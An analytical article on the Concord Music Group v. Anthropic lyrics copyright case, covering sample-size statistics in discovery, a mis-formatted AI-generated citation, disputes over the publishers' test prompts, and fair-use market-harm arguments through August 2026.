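Because *p* is now in the denominator, an event one-tenth as common needs a sample about ten times as large. In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2021) calculated that a relative margin of 10% requires about 3,500 records if the event occurs in 1 record out of 10, but 3.8 million if it occurs in 1 out of 10,000. When they tried a sample of 600 on an event with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the supposed 95% confidence interval contained the true value only about 6% of the time, because most samples of that size contain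 no cases.

For a rare event, the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of times it appears in the sample. If 1 prompt-output pair in 10,000 concerns lyrics, a sample of 1 million pairs would contain about 100 such pairs, and the margin would be 1.96 divided by 10, or about 20%. The table gives the same calculation for larger samples and for the 0.006% rate that the parties used.

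| Sample size | Lyric pairs at 1 in 10,000 | Relative margin | Lyric pairs at 0.006% | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 20% | 60 | 25% |
| 5 million | 500 | 9% | 300 | 11% |
| 25 million | 2,500 | 4% | 1,500 | 5% |

If 500 pairs in a sample of 5 million concerned lyrics, the true share would probably lie between 0.009% and 0.011%. The size of the full dataset hardly affects the precision of the estimate as long as the sample is a small part of it, so a million random records are about as useful from a set of 800 million as from a set of 200 million.

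### One million, 25 million or five million

The publishers asked for 24.5 million records, and Anthropic offered 1 million. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) explains both calculations. The two sides agreed on 95% confidence, and the publishers accepted Anthropic's assumed rate of 0.006% for the sake of argument. Their sample sizes differed because the publishers set the relative margin of error at 5% and Anthropic set it at 25%. The formula divides by the square of the margin, so a margin one-fifth as wide requires 25 times as many records.

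The 0.006% figure was an assumption used to choose a sample size, not a measurement, so it is not evidence of how often people asked Claude for lyrics. Chen thought lyric requests were exceptionally rare, based on a manual review of some prompts and outputs, and wrote that without a pilot sample the rate "could easily be as low as 0.01%", which is still higher than 0.006%.

The publishers argued that a single rate could not cover all the kinds of prompts they wanted to study. As an example of something rare but important, they cited "Anthropic's founder using Claude to search for Publishers' lyrics", which they alleged had happened. Rarer kinds of prompts do require a larger sample. If a sample of 1 million contains 60 lyric requests, and 1 in 20 of those asks for an adaptation of an existing song, the sample will contain only about three requests for adaptations, too few for a useful estimate.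 A sample of 25 million would contain about 75.

Anthropic replied that the publishers were contradicting themselves. They had alleged in their amended complaint that "literally millions" of Claude records contained the term "lyric", but now they were treating lyric requests as rare events that needed an enormous sample. Even out of 999 million records, two million would be 0.2%, more than 30 times the assumed rate. At 0.2%, a sample of 1 million would contain about 2,000 cases, which is plenty. But a record can contain the word "lyric" without anyone having asked for lyrics, as in a student's essay on lyric poetry, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

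Chen also objected to the cost of reviewing more records than necessary, calling oversized samples "an unethical waste of resources".

The two sides also disagreed about how to sample the records. By Chen's account, the publishers wanted records from a fixed set of days before and after the complaint. She answered that those days might include too many or too few weekends, miss the growth in Claude's user base, or coincide with a marketing campaign. They would also fall when the publishers' investigators were most likely to be testing Claude. Anthropic wanted every record in the six months to have an equal chance of selection. Anthropic had the better argument, because a larger sample does not correct for a bad choice of days.

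At a hearing on 13 May, van Keulen indicated that she would probably reject both sample sizes and that a 25% margin was likely "too large", according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* (2025). The experts' positions were closer than the lawyers'. The publishers' expert, Buchan, accepted margins from 5% to 25% and Chen accepted 10% to 50%, so both accepted margins from 10% to 25%.

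On 23 May, Van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million prompt-output pairs, choosing a relative margin of error of about 11.3% (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions*, 2025). Such an odd figure suggests that she settled on 5 million first and calculated the margin from it. The margin will be smaller if lyric requests are more common than 0.006%, and larger if they are rarer.

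Anthropic had to randomly select 2.5 million pairs from 22 September to 18 October 2023 and another 2.5 million from the rest of the period. Half the sample therefore comes from the first 27 of the 183 days. This makes it easier to compare Claude before and after the lawsuit, but it also means that a percentage calculated from the whole sample isn't a direct estimate for the full dataset.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 30 million records before the suit and 270 million after it, and that lyrics made up 0.02% of the earlier records and 0.01% of the later ones. The sample would contain 500 lyric pairs from the first period and 250 from the second, or 0.015% overall. Applying that rate to all 300 million records gives 45,000, which is too high. A six-month estimate from this sample has to calculate each period separately and add the results, which gives the correct total of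 33,000.

### The false citation in Chen's declaration

At the start of the May hearing, Oppenheim told van Keulen that Chen had cited an article that did not exist. Chen had written that statisticians widely accept a 25% relative margin for extremely rare events, and her footnote cited a paper in *The American Statistician* by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel. Both are academic philosophers, and Dutant confirmed he had never worked with Staffel. Oppenheim asked the judge to strike the whole declaration.

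Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, explained the error two days later in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague had found a real article through Google to support Chen's statement. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked it to format the citation. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The firm missed this when it checked the citations, along with smaller errors in two others.

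The real article, by McGrath and Burke, recommends relative margins between 10% and 50%. Anthropic's lawyers said this supported Chen. The publishers disagreed in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), arguing that such a wide range does not make 25% a settled standard. Chen's margin falls within the range, but so does the 11.3% that van Keulen chose, and the article gives no reason to prefer Chen's.

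Van Keulen called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but considered the matter less grave than it had first appeared, because the article was real and a person had found it. She struck only paragraph 9, which contained the claim about the 25% margin. She also wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration and that this influenced her conclusion.

It is hard to tell how much the mistake hurt Anthropic. Chen's arithmetic was correct, and 5 million records is much closer to Anthropic's proposal than to the publishers', though the 11.3% margin of error is closer to what the publishers wanted.

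### Records that matched songs in the suit

Anthropic also produced about 15,000 prompt-output pairs from the same six months by searching for the songs in the suit. It searched for strings of words from the lyrics, and for song titles near words such as "lyrics". For the 317 songs with distinctive titles, the publishers wanted every record that contained both the title and the word "lyrics", while Anthropic wanted only those where the two were within five words of each other. In March 2025 van Keulen set the limit at 20 words. The parties had already agreed on separate searches for the other 183 songs, which had titles, like "With You", that are common in ordinary text.

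These records can show that a particular user asked for a particular song and what Claude returned, but not how common such requests were, because Anthropic selected the records for matching the songs. The publishers themselves said in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) that the 15,000 records were not a sample "in any sense". They planned to use the records as examples of infringement involving real users.

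At a hearing in October 2025, one of Anthropic's lawyers said this set came from a search for general words such as "song" and "lyrics". The publishers called that a misrepresentation, and Anthropic's own written account also refers to titles and lyrics from the songs in the suit. A search for existing songs will miss most requests for synthetic lyrics, because someone who asks for a new song about a lighthouse keeper has no reason to mention "Uptown Funk". The random sample doesn't depend on search terms, so it avoids this problem.

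### The publishers' own test prompts

The publishers and their investigators had also been asking Claude for lyrics, before and after they sued. By May 2025 they had given Anthropic about 4,659 prompt-output pairs from these tests, which they said were all the ones they had relied on. Anthropic wanted the rest, including failed attempts. It argued that if each success had taken hundreds of attempts, the publishers could hardly say that Claude gave out lyrics easily.

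The publishers refused because US law protects work product, the material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. A party can lose some of that protection by using part of the material as evidence, because showing the court only the helpful results would be unfair. In May, Van Keulen agreed with the publishers that the prompts were work product and found Anthropic's request too broad, but she left open the possibility of a narrower one.

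On 12 October 2025 Magistrate Judge van Keulen gave Anthropic part of what it wanted, ordering the publishers to disclose how many of their own prompts were in the 5 million sample and how many of those had and had not produced lyrics. The publishers intended to argue that the guardrails had failed in the publishers' own tests, so Anthropic was entitled to know how often the guardrails had worked. In November she ordered the same counts for the 15,000 records but barred questions about them in depositions (interviews of witnesses under oath), according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic that it should be allowed* (2025).

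The counts for the random sample matter because half of that sample comes from the four weeks before the publishers sued, when their investigators may have been using Claude heavily. Suppose again that those weeks produced 30 million records, so that 1 in 12 entered the sample. If investigators had sent 1,200 prompts, about 100 would be in it. At the assumed rate of 0.006%, ordinary users would account for 150 lyric requests in the same half, so anyone who did not remove the investigators' prompts would overestimate demand by two-thirds.

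At a hearing on 16 December, Anthropic again asked for the prompts themselves, and the publishers called the request an overbroad third attempt to get around the protection, Law360 reported. By then the publishers had said that their investigator and other witnesses would testify that they got infringing lyrics despite the guardrails, with prompts "anyone could do". Van Keulen thought such testimony raised questions about how the successful prompts differed from the failed ones, whether the investigators had used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), and whether ordinary users would write similar prompts. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* describes her ruling of 18 December.

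Van Keulen ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt and output, including failures, from tests that investigators and client witnesses ran after the lawsuit began. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision*, this covered prompts that lawyers had written for an investigator to use, but not those that lawyers had submitted themselves. Prompts from before the suit stayed protected. The publishers planned to use those tests mainly to show that Claude could easily produce lyrics and that Anthropic had infringed wilfully. She thought the numbers would be enough for cross-examination.

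She also ordered the publishers to provide more detailed counts for the tests before the suit, the tests after it and their prompts in the 5 million sample. They had to report how many outputs they considered infringing, how many the parties disputed, how often the guardrails had activated and how many other outputs were harmless. The disputed outputs included cases where Claude had allegedly invented words for a real song. She reasoned that Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator" if the publishers were "supplying the numerator".

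*Split decision* called the ruling "a huge victory for Anthropic" and compared an investigator whose prompts succeed 1% of the time with one whose prompts always succeed. Both investigators can produce a page of copied lyrics, but only the second has shown that the guardrails barely work. To show market dilution, the publishers need real users' records, because a test prompt that gets Claude to recite "Roar" is no evidence of demand for new songs.

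## March 2026: the publishers' three claims of market harm

By March 2026 the publishers had Anthropic's records of real requests to Claude, and on the 23rd they asked Judge Lee to rule for them without a trial. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026), they filed the motion with a 47-page statement of 218 facts that they called undisputed. Anthropic could still contest any of them. PayAuthors reported that the publishers first released a redacted copy of the motion, then refiled a fuller public version on 22 September.

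On the fourth fair use factor, the publishers say that Claude's copies and adaptations replace licensed lyrics, that its new lyrics dilute the market, and that Anthropic's training on lyrics without payment undercuts the sale of training licences. They present these as independent harms, so they could lose on one and still win the factor on another.

### Copies in place of licensed lyrics

Licensed lyrics usually pass through several companies before anyone reads them. LyricFind and Musixmatch, for example, sublicense the publishers' lyrics to Google, Lyrics.com and others, so someone who searches Google for "White Christmas" can read the words on the results page. The publishers also deal directly with Facebook, YouTube, Genius and the streaming services.

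People use these services to look up song lyrics, identify a song from a line they remember, or find a translation. Concord Music Group says in its motion that Claude has given out the publishers' lyrics in response to all three kinds of request. According to Music Business Worldwide, the publishers cite Anthropic's records, in which Claude reproduced lyrics for users who wanted translations, chords, homework help or articles designed to rank well in search engines.

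Some of the traffic lyrics sites lose to Claude would not count as copyright harm. Copyright doesn't protect song titles, so if a user types half a line and Claude replies with only the title, Genius may lose a visit, but Claude has taken nothing the publishers own. A translation of the whole lyric is different, because the copyright owner controls translations.

Relying on *Campbell*'s rule about widespread conduct, the publishers argue that the market for licensing lyrics would collapse if every chatbot gave them out without paying. They put no figure on lost fees in this part of the motion. Their prediction is plausible, since Google would have little reason to keep paying for lyrics that its competitors got for nothing. Even Judge Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey* that harm would be "easier to conclude" if a model could regurgitate the books it had copied.

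The better Claude's guardrails work, the less this claim helps the publishers show that training itself is unfair. Anthropic treats recited lyrics as a bug that the guardrails are meant to stop, according to Complete Music Update. The publishers reply that the guardrails still fail, citing lyrics that Claude produced after they sued, including those of "American Girl" and "Dog Days Are Over". These few examples prove that the guardrails sometimes fail, but not how often.

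The publishers make a similar argument about adaptations. Besides karaoke products, sheet music and greeting cards, they license lyrics for samples, remixes and interpolations (parts of an old song performed again within a new one). They say Claude combines their lyrics with other text in many of the same ways, and that some of the results could damage a song's reputation.

The comparison fits some of these products better than others. Claude writes text, so it can't supply a sample or a karaoke backing track. It can write out a song's lyrics with the chords above them, which is most of what a beginner's songbook offers, or rework a verse for a birthday card. If Claude did that for everyone, a company that sells songbooks or cards might well stop paying for licences.

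### The jingle and the playlist

The publishers rely on *Kadrey* and the Copyright Office's report for their market dilution claim, and offer two examples of how synthetic lyrics might replace human ones.

In the publishers' first claim, an advertiser gets words for a jingle from Claude instead of paying a songwriter whose lyrics Anthropic used for training. This is plausible, but the songwriter loses a commission to write new lyrics, while section 107 concerns the market for the work that the defendant copied. To show harm to one of the 499 songs, the publishers would need an advertiser who would otherwise have licensed that song. Advertisers often license hits because audiences already know them, and new lyrics from Claude can't offer that familiarity.

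In the other example, Spotify's software fills a place on a playlist with a song whose lyrics came from an AI system, displacing a song with human-written lyrics. This fits the statute better, because the displaced song is an existing work. The listener didn't choose either song, so fame may protect the publishers' catalogues less than Chhabria thought it would protect well-known novelists. However, the displaced song could be any of the millions on Spotify.

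As evidence that this is already happening, the publishers say in a passage quoted by Complete Music Update that people use Claude to produce lyrics "in huge numbers". Oppenheim gave a figure for this in October. The publishers also say that songs made with "tools like Claude" are saturating streaming platforms and climbing the Billboard charts, and they cite an estimate by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks accounted for 3% of its streams by January 2026.

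A week after the motion, the RIAA and seven other music organisations supplied more evidence in the *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2026). Some of the plaintiffs belong to these organisations. The organisations noted that Spotify had removed millions of "spammy" tracks and had acknowledged that such material can dilute the royalty pool. Spotify isn't a party to the case, so it has less reason than a publisher to exaggerate this. But tracks that Spotify removes stop earning royalties, so not every upload costs songwriters money.

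The phrase "tools like Claude" obscures a gap in this evidence. Claude's lyrics earn streaming royalties only after somebody turns them into recorded songs that people play. RIAA's main example of mass production is Suno, which generates complete songs and, according to a pitch to investors, creates as much music as Spotify's whole catalogue every two weeks. RIAA says that some song generators use text-writing AI for their lyrics, but it doesn't say that Suno uses Claude. Suno's output is therefore good evidence that there are many AI songs, but it is a poor guide to how many began with Claude.

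The rule about widespread conduct may help the publishers here because it lets a court look beyond one company, but it covers only conduct "of the sort" in which the defendant engaged. Judge Lee could reasonably find that training a text model on lyrics and training a music generator on recordings are the same sort of conduct, or that the difference is important.

The publishers also quote interviews that Anthropic used Claude to conduct with creative professionals. The interviewees used Claude themselves, but some feared that AI would "infinitely generate new music" or that "the artistic economy collapses". Anthropic has described one such project, in which Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals, 125 of them in creative work. Participants commented positively on most topics, but artist displacement was among the exceptions. The Decoder reported that the creatives repeatedly raised economic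 worries, and that one voice actor said some kinds of voice work had "essentially died".

One advantage of these interviews as evidence is that the defendant collected them for its own purposes and not for the lawsuit. They show that people who know the tools take the danger seriously, but they don't measure it, and the loss of voice work isn't evidence about demand for lyrics. RIAA cites a forecast that creators could lose 24% of their income within two years, and the same caution applies to it. The forecast comes from CISAC, an international body for societies that collect creators' royalties, and its members have a direct interest in the result.

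### How extra streams shrink a publisher's share

The publishers' argument about the royalty pool is easiest to check with small numbers. Suppose a streaming service has $100 to share out for 1,000 streams, and one publisher's songs account for 100 of them. The publisher gets 10% of the pool, or $10. If listeners also play AI songs 50 times, the publisher has 100 of 1,050 streams, and its payment falls to $9.52.

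In general, if the pool is *P*, the publisher has *s* streams, all the non-AI songs together have *T*, and the AI songs add *a*, then:

$$\text{payment} = P \times \frac{s}{T+a}$$

The publisher loses a fraction *a*/(*T* + *a*) of its income, which is the AI songs' share of all streams. In the example, that is 50 out of 1,050, or 4.8%.

The example assumes that the pool stays at $100, that the AI streams add to existing listening, and that the service pays the same rate for them as for other streams. Changing the first two assumptions gives quite different results.

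| What the 50 AI streams do | Publisher's streams | Pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to existing listening | 100 of 1,050 | $100 | $9.52 |
| Replace everyone's streams in proportion | 95 of 1,000 | $100 | $9.50 |
| Replace only this publisher's streams | 50 of 1,000 | $100 | $5.00 |
| Replace only other companies' streams | 100 of 1,000 | $100 | $10.00 |
| Add to listening and bring in revenue | 100 of 1,050 | $105 | $10.00 |

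If AI songs draw evenly on everyone's streams, it hardly matters whether they add to total listening or replace other songs. The harm to publishers depends much more on whose streams they replace and whether the royalty pool is fixed. Streaming services generally set the pool as a share of their revenue, so it would grow if AI songs attracted subscribers. The publishers could reasonably doubt that many people subscribe to Spotify for AI songs.

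The third assumption can also be false. If the service refuses to pay for AI streams and leaves them out of the count, the publisher's payment stays at $10.

The same arithmetic applies to songs written by people. A new human-written song that gets 50 streams also costs the publisher 48 cents, and copyright gives the publisher no claim for that loss. Some songs are also written partly by a person and partly by AI. A songwriter who composes a tune and asks Claude for the second verse still earns royalties, so in that case some of the money the publishers lose goes to another human songwriter.

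EFF, a digital-rights group, attacks the argument more directly in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The brief was one of four that outsiders filed in support of Anthropic, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. EFF first objects that the publishers are looking at the wrong use. Anthropic has to justify copying lyrics to build Claude, and EFF thinks what other people later do with Claude is irrelevant. It cites *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), in which the Supreme Court allowed Sony to keep selling video recorders. That is an odd case to choose, because the Court reached its decision by examining what viewers did with the recorders.

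EFF's argument is stronger when it relies on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), which concerned Google's searchable scans of books. The appeals court accepted that the short extracts Google displayed would sometimes lose an author a sale, such as when a reader needed only one fact, but it did not treat that loss as copyright harm because nobody owns facts. By the same reasoning, a listener who wants any sad country song and gets one with lyrics by Claude is not looking for something a publisher owns.

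RIAA answers that AI developers copy lyrics in full, including the protected expression, because that expression is valuable for making competing songs. How closely the case resembles *Authors Guild* therefore depends partly on the factual question of how much Claude learned from songwriters' particular wording and how much from the conventions of songwriting.

EFF would also leave it to Congress to address new technologies. It notes that portrait painters feared the camera, but that portrait painting later revived. The parallel is incomplete because building a camera didn't require copying portraits.

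### The link between dilution and these lyrics

Even if dilution counts as market harm and AI songs are causing it, the publishers have to connect it to the copying in this case. They do so briefly in their motion, arguing that Claude's lyrics displace the human-written lyrics "that enabled them". In full, the argument is that Anthropic copied the lyrics, training on them taught Claude to write songs, and those songs now compete with the originals.

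The middle step is the weakest. A model trained on many lyrics will probably write better ones, but that doesn't show that these 499, among billions of other texts, improved Claude's lyrics.

The publishers' argument under the first factor makes the problem worse. They want to stop Anthropic from defending its use of lyrics by citing Claude's other abilities, so they say that no evidence connects training on their lyrics with Claude's ability to write code or interpret radiology images. They also quote a sworn declaration by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said that the company has "no interest" in the publishers' works specifically and that works of similar types are "fungible for purposes of the model", meaning interchangeable.

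The publishers take this to mean that Anthropic could have left their lyrics out, which is a good argument against any claim that it needed them. But if one lyric is as useful as another, Claude would write much the same songs without these 499, so copying them caused very little of the dilution. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that any individual piece of training data has only a marginal effect, according to MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

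In the royalty example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that Claude wrote the lyrics heard in 5 of the 50 AI streams. Those five would reduce the publisher's payment from $10 to about $9.95. If four of them would have happened even without training on the works in the lawsuit, the copying would account for about one cent of the 48 cents lost to all 50 AI streams.

The fourth factor concerns widespread conduct, so the publishers can strengthen the link by asking Judge Lee to compare Claude with a model trained on no unlicensed lyrics, instead of one that lacks only their 499. That model's training data would still include poems, hymns, old folk songs and a great deal of writing about music. The model would probably write worse pop songs, but how much worse is hard to guess. A developer could measure the difference by training two otherwise identical models, one with modern lyrics and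 one without, and asking listeners or songwriters to judge the results.

Anthropic is much better placed than the publishers to run that experiment, and it has the burden of proving fair use. The publishers quote *Campbell* to argue that a defendant will struggle to prove fair use "without favorable evidence about relevant markets". They could argue that any uncertainty about what the lyrics contributed should count against Anthropic. Kaplan's declaration provides some of the missing evidence, but Kaplan is an Anthropic executive and the declaration is not a test of how Claude writes songs.

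Other evidence in the motion connects Anthropic's training to lyrics more closely, but only to existing lyrics. Anthropic published a dataset for finetuning, the further training that shapes how a model answers, on the sharing site Hugging Face. The publishers say that the dataset contains requests for the words of songs in the suit, and that Anthropic's reviewers chose accurate lyrics and rejected inaccurate ones. If they are right, this supports the claim that Anthropic wanted Claude to recite lyrics, but it doesn't show where Claude learned to write new ones.

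The connection to training is also obvious where users asked for something new and Claude gave them the publishers' lyrics. But those answers are copies, so any harm they do should be counted as harm from replacing licensed lyrics.

### The market for training licences

The publishers' evidence of a market for training licences was much stronger than in March 2025, when Judge Lee refused to define such a market for an injunction. They now say that copyright owners have made hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and that they have licensed their own works for training to several companies, including the music generator Udio and Klay Vision, which is building a music platform.

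The RIAA gives dates for many of the music industry's deals. The music publisher Kobalt reached an agreement with the AI company ElevenLabs in August 2025. Universal Music Group made deals with Udio and Stability AI that October, and Warner followed in November. Klay Vision also signed deals with all three major record companies in November. Almost all of these deals came after Judge Lee's ruling, so her view that the market was still unsettled may be out of date.

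The size of the market is less clear than RIAA suggests. RIAA says that researchers expect licensing of AI training data to exceed $30 billion by 2034, but the two forecasts it cites are lower, at close to $30 billion and about $23 billion. Both cover training data in general, of which lyrics are presumably a small part.

Most of the music deals also differ from the licence that Anthropic would have needed. Udio and Klay Vision make music products, while Anthropic makes a general-purpose chatbot that can write a song among many other things. Musixmatch's October 2025 deals to license lyrics for AI from Universal, Sony and Warner's publishing companies are the nearest match for the type of work. OpenAI's agreements with news organisations such as the Associated Press and *Time* are the nearest match for the type of buyer. RIAA's list contains no deal in which the developer of a general-purpose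 chatbot paid for lyrics.

The publishers can reply that they need only show that a market is likely to develop, and that deals on both sides of the gap make this one likely. That seems reasonable. Book and news publishers have a similar interest in the outcome. Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild were among four organisations that filed a joint brief supporting the motion.

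EFF doubts that licensing could work for the web as a whole. Common Crawl alone holds more than 9.5 petabytes of data belonging to countless owners, many of whom are impossible to trace. EFF fears that only the richest AI companies could afford the licences. RIAA responds that streaming services already license tens of millions of recordings, and that Anthropic, which was raising money at a valuation of $380 billion, can afford to pay.

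Both could be right, because they describe different markets. A developer would find it very hard to license every blog and forum post. Lyrics are much easier to license, since a few large publishers control a great many of them and companies such as LyricFind already handle the rights in bulk. If Judge Lee considers lyrics separately, the practical objection to licensing becomes much weaker.

### Why critics call the claim circular

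A more serious objection is that the claim assumes what the publishers have to prove. It runs as follows:

1. Anthropic trained on the lyrics without paying.
2. The publishers therefore lost a licence fee.
3. The lost fee is market harm, which counts against fair use.
4. But Anthropic owed a fee only if its use was not fair.

Under the same reasoning, even a critic who quotes a novel in a review would lose a fair-use defense. EFF quotes the passage in *Google v. Oracle* where the Supreme Court warned about this "danger of circularity". Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licensing fees for AI training as market harm.

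RIAA argues that the danger disappears once a market is real. Under *Texaco* and later cases, courts count fees only from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". RIAA says the rulings AI companies cite involved markets that barely existed, such as licences for a student choir to use snippets of songs.

This partly answers the objection because it stops owners from claiming imaginary fees, but a real market doesn't prove that buyers legally needed what they bought. A cautious company may buy a licence because it is cheaper than a lawsuit. Major record companies had sued Udio before it made its deals with Universal and Warner. If such payments were enough to establish market harm, copyright owners could narrow fair use by threatening to sue and then citing the settlements.

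RIAA tries to distinguish *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), in which a publisher had printed small images of concert posters in a book about the Grateful Dead. RIAA says the archive that owned the posters failed to show any market for such a use. But the archive had pointed to licences it had sold for its images, and the court answered that an owner can't block transformative uses merely by developing a market for them. The same court had counted the lost fees in *Texaco*, but in that case it had found that the photocopying wasn't transformative.

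Together, these rulings make the training-licence claim depend heavily on the first factor. If Judge Lee finds that training Claude on lyrics was transformative, the deals with Udio and Klay Vision may count for little. If she finds it was not, they become good evidence of what Anthropic should have paid. RIAA disagrees that a transformative purpose would settle the matter. It argues that since *Warhol* a court must still ask whether the copying produced works that compete with the originals.

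RIAA illustrates the point with Meta's example in *Kadrey* of an artist who copies books to make confetti. Meta meant to show that copyright doesn't cover every use of a book. RIAA replies that nobody reads confetti instead of a novel, whereas people can listen to an AI-written song instead of a human one. That distinction is fair, but RIAA is defending the claim about lost training fees by going back to market dilution, which the publishers had presented as a separate harm.

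## April to September 2026: Anthropic's answer and the publishers' reply

Anthropic responded on 20 April 2026 with a single brief that opposed the publishers' motion and asked Judge Lee to rule that training Claude on lyrics was fair use. Technology groups, a digital-rights group and two law professors then filed briefs supporting Anthropic, mostly to dispute the market-dilution theory. The publishers replied in August.

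### Substitution or competition

Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares Claude's training to the way a person reads and rereads poems, stories and lyrics and then "internalises the themes, substance and style of these materials". Anthropic calls the training transformative because the resulting model can reason, explain and write code in addition to writing songs.

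It then argues that dilution is "not legally viable" as a kind of market harm, and that fair use is "anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition". On this view, fair use depends mainly on whether Anthropic used the lyrics for the same purpose as the originals, or a very similar one. If a transformative use merely lets a new competitor into the market, copyright law does not address that competition.

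This argument applies the first factor's test to the fourth. If Judge Lee accepts it, a finding that training is transformative would leave the publishers little to argue about new lyrics. *Campbell* gives Anthropic some support, because the Supreme Court said there that when a use is transformative, market harm "may not be so readily inferred". But a copyright owner can still prove harm that a court won't presume.

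CCIA (2026), a trade body for technology companies, told Judge Lee that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit has ever treated the creation of new, non-infringing work as market harm. Its brief cites *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a Ninth Circuit case that is harder for the publishers than *Sega*. Connectix copied the software inside Sony's PlayStation to build a program that played PlayStation games on a computer. The court found fair use although the program competed with the console and the court accepted that Sony might lose money. But as in *Sega*, Connectix copied the software to learn how it worked, and its finished product contained none of Sony's code.

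Anthropic adds that even if dilution counts, the publishers "have not met their burden to show undisputed market harm". That is a reasonable objection to the publishers' motion, which Anthropic can defeat with enough evidence for a jury to find that the harm is small. But to win its own motion, Anthropic has to prove fair use, so pointing to a gap in the evidence may not be enough.

### What Universal told its investors

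Anthropic cited Universal Music Group's own statements as evidence. In March 2026, Universal told investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue", according to PayAuthors. National Law Review attributed the remark to an executive named Nash on an earnings call and compared it with Universal's 2024 complaint against Suno, which alleged that AI songs would "substantially dilute the royalty pools".

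The remark weakens the publishers' case because it covers all AI music. If all the songs from Suno, Udio and their rivals don't yet matter to Universal's revenue, songs with lyrics by Claude must matter even less. Universal also had reason to be careful in making it, since investors can sue a company that misleads them.

It is weaker evidence about future harm. To investors, a loss is "material" if it is big enough to affect a decision to buy or sell shares. A company with $10 billion in revenue could lose $50 million to AI songs and truthfully call the loss immaterial. Nash was also describing the present, while the fourth factor extends to potential markets. And Universal is probably better protected than most, because it can press a streaming service to remove AI tracks or pay less for them, which a songwriter with a small publisher can't do.

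Deezer's figures, which RIAA cites in support of the publishers, may help explain how AI songs can be so numerous and still cost Universal little. In September 2025 Deezer was receiving over 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 28% of everything delivered to it. By November it was receiving 50,000 a day, or 34%. Yet AI tracks made up only 3% of its streams in January 2026, according to an estimate the publishers cite. A track that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool, so upload counts greatly overstate the loss. They are better evidence that new songwriters will struggle to get noticed, as Judge Chhabria feared new novelists would.

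A jury could reasonably read Nash's remark as describing harm that hasn't happened yet. That is probably enough to keep the publishers from winning on dilution without a trial, but it is much less clear that it is enough for Anthropic to win.

### Who causes Claude to give out lyrics

Anthropic argues that when Claude reproduces existing lyrics, the person who typed the prompt is the direct infringer. PayAuthors reported that Anthropic also says the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in the case, and that the company has long used guardrails and later strengthened them. Anthropic says copies are rare and unintended, according to Complete Music Update's *Anthropic’s supporters tell court “novel” fair use arguments* (2026).

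By then the publishers had dropped their claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement. Anthropic says they did so the night before it filed. Their remaining argument is that Anthropic itself makes the copies when Claude answers.

A company is a direct infringer only if its own conduct caused the copying. In *VHT v. Zillow*, the Ninth Circuit looked for evidence that a website had exercised control beyond its general operation, selected the material or instigated the copying. The publishers say that guardrails are evidence of control, because a company that can block lyrics decides whether its model outputs them. One problem with this argument is that a company with no guardrails would look less responsible. The training is better evidence for the publishers, because Claude could recite "Roar" from the title alone, whereas a photocopier can copy only the text a customer brings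 to it.

Even if users are the infringers, a judge could treat lost visits to licensed lyrics sites as an effect of the training. The copyright scholars Lee and Tushnet (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors*, disagree. They read *Warhol* as requiring courts to analyse each use separately, so that training is one use and an infringing answer from Claude is another. They add that once the publishers have dropped their claims about users, nobody can impute those users' infringement to Anthropic. If Judge Lee accepts both arguments, the harm from copied lyrics might not count anywhere in the case.

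A strict separation would also weaken Anthropic's defence, because the public benefits from training through what people later do with Claude. EFF says that third parties' uses of an AI tool have no part in the fair use analysis, but it also praises generative AI for what artists have made with it, including a portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler on display at San Francisco's airport. If Judge Lee counts what users create as a benefit of training, it is hard to see why she should ignore the harm their creations do to songwriters.

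### The publishers' reply of 17 August

The publishers filed one document opposing Anthropic's motion and defending their own. The table compares the main positions, as PayAuthors summarised them.

| Issue | Anthropic | The publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It trained Claude on lyrics along with billions of other works, which is transformative. | It copied whole lyrics so that Claude could output copies, adaptations and machine-made substitutes. |
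| Need | It swept up lyrics with other web text. | If it had no particular need for the lyrics, it had no justification for copying them. |
| Harm | Universal itself sees no material dilution. | Harm need only be likely if the use became widespread. |
| Earlier rulings | *Bartz* and *Kadrey* held that training was fair use. | Those courts found no infringing output and too little evidence of harm. |

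The publishers sharply rejected the idea that Claude's other abilities justify copying songs. They wrote that Anthropic couldn't say "with a straight face" that it copied "American Pie" to train Claude to write code or do drug research. They added that "AI technology is not alchemy", according to MLex's *Music publishers say Claude AI does not ‘transform’ copied lyrics* (2026).

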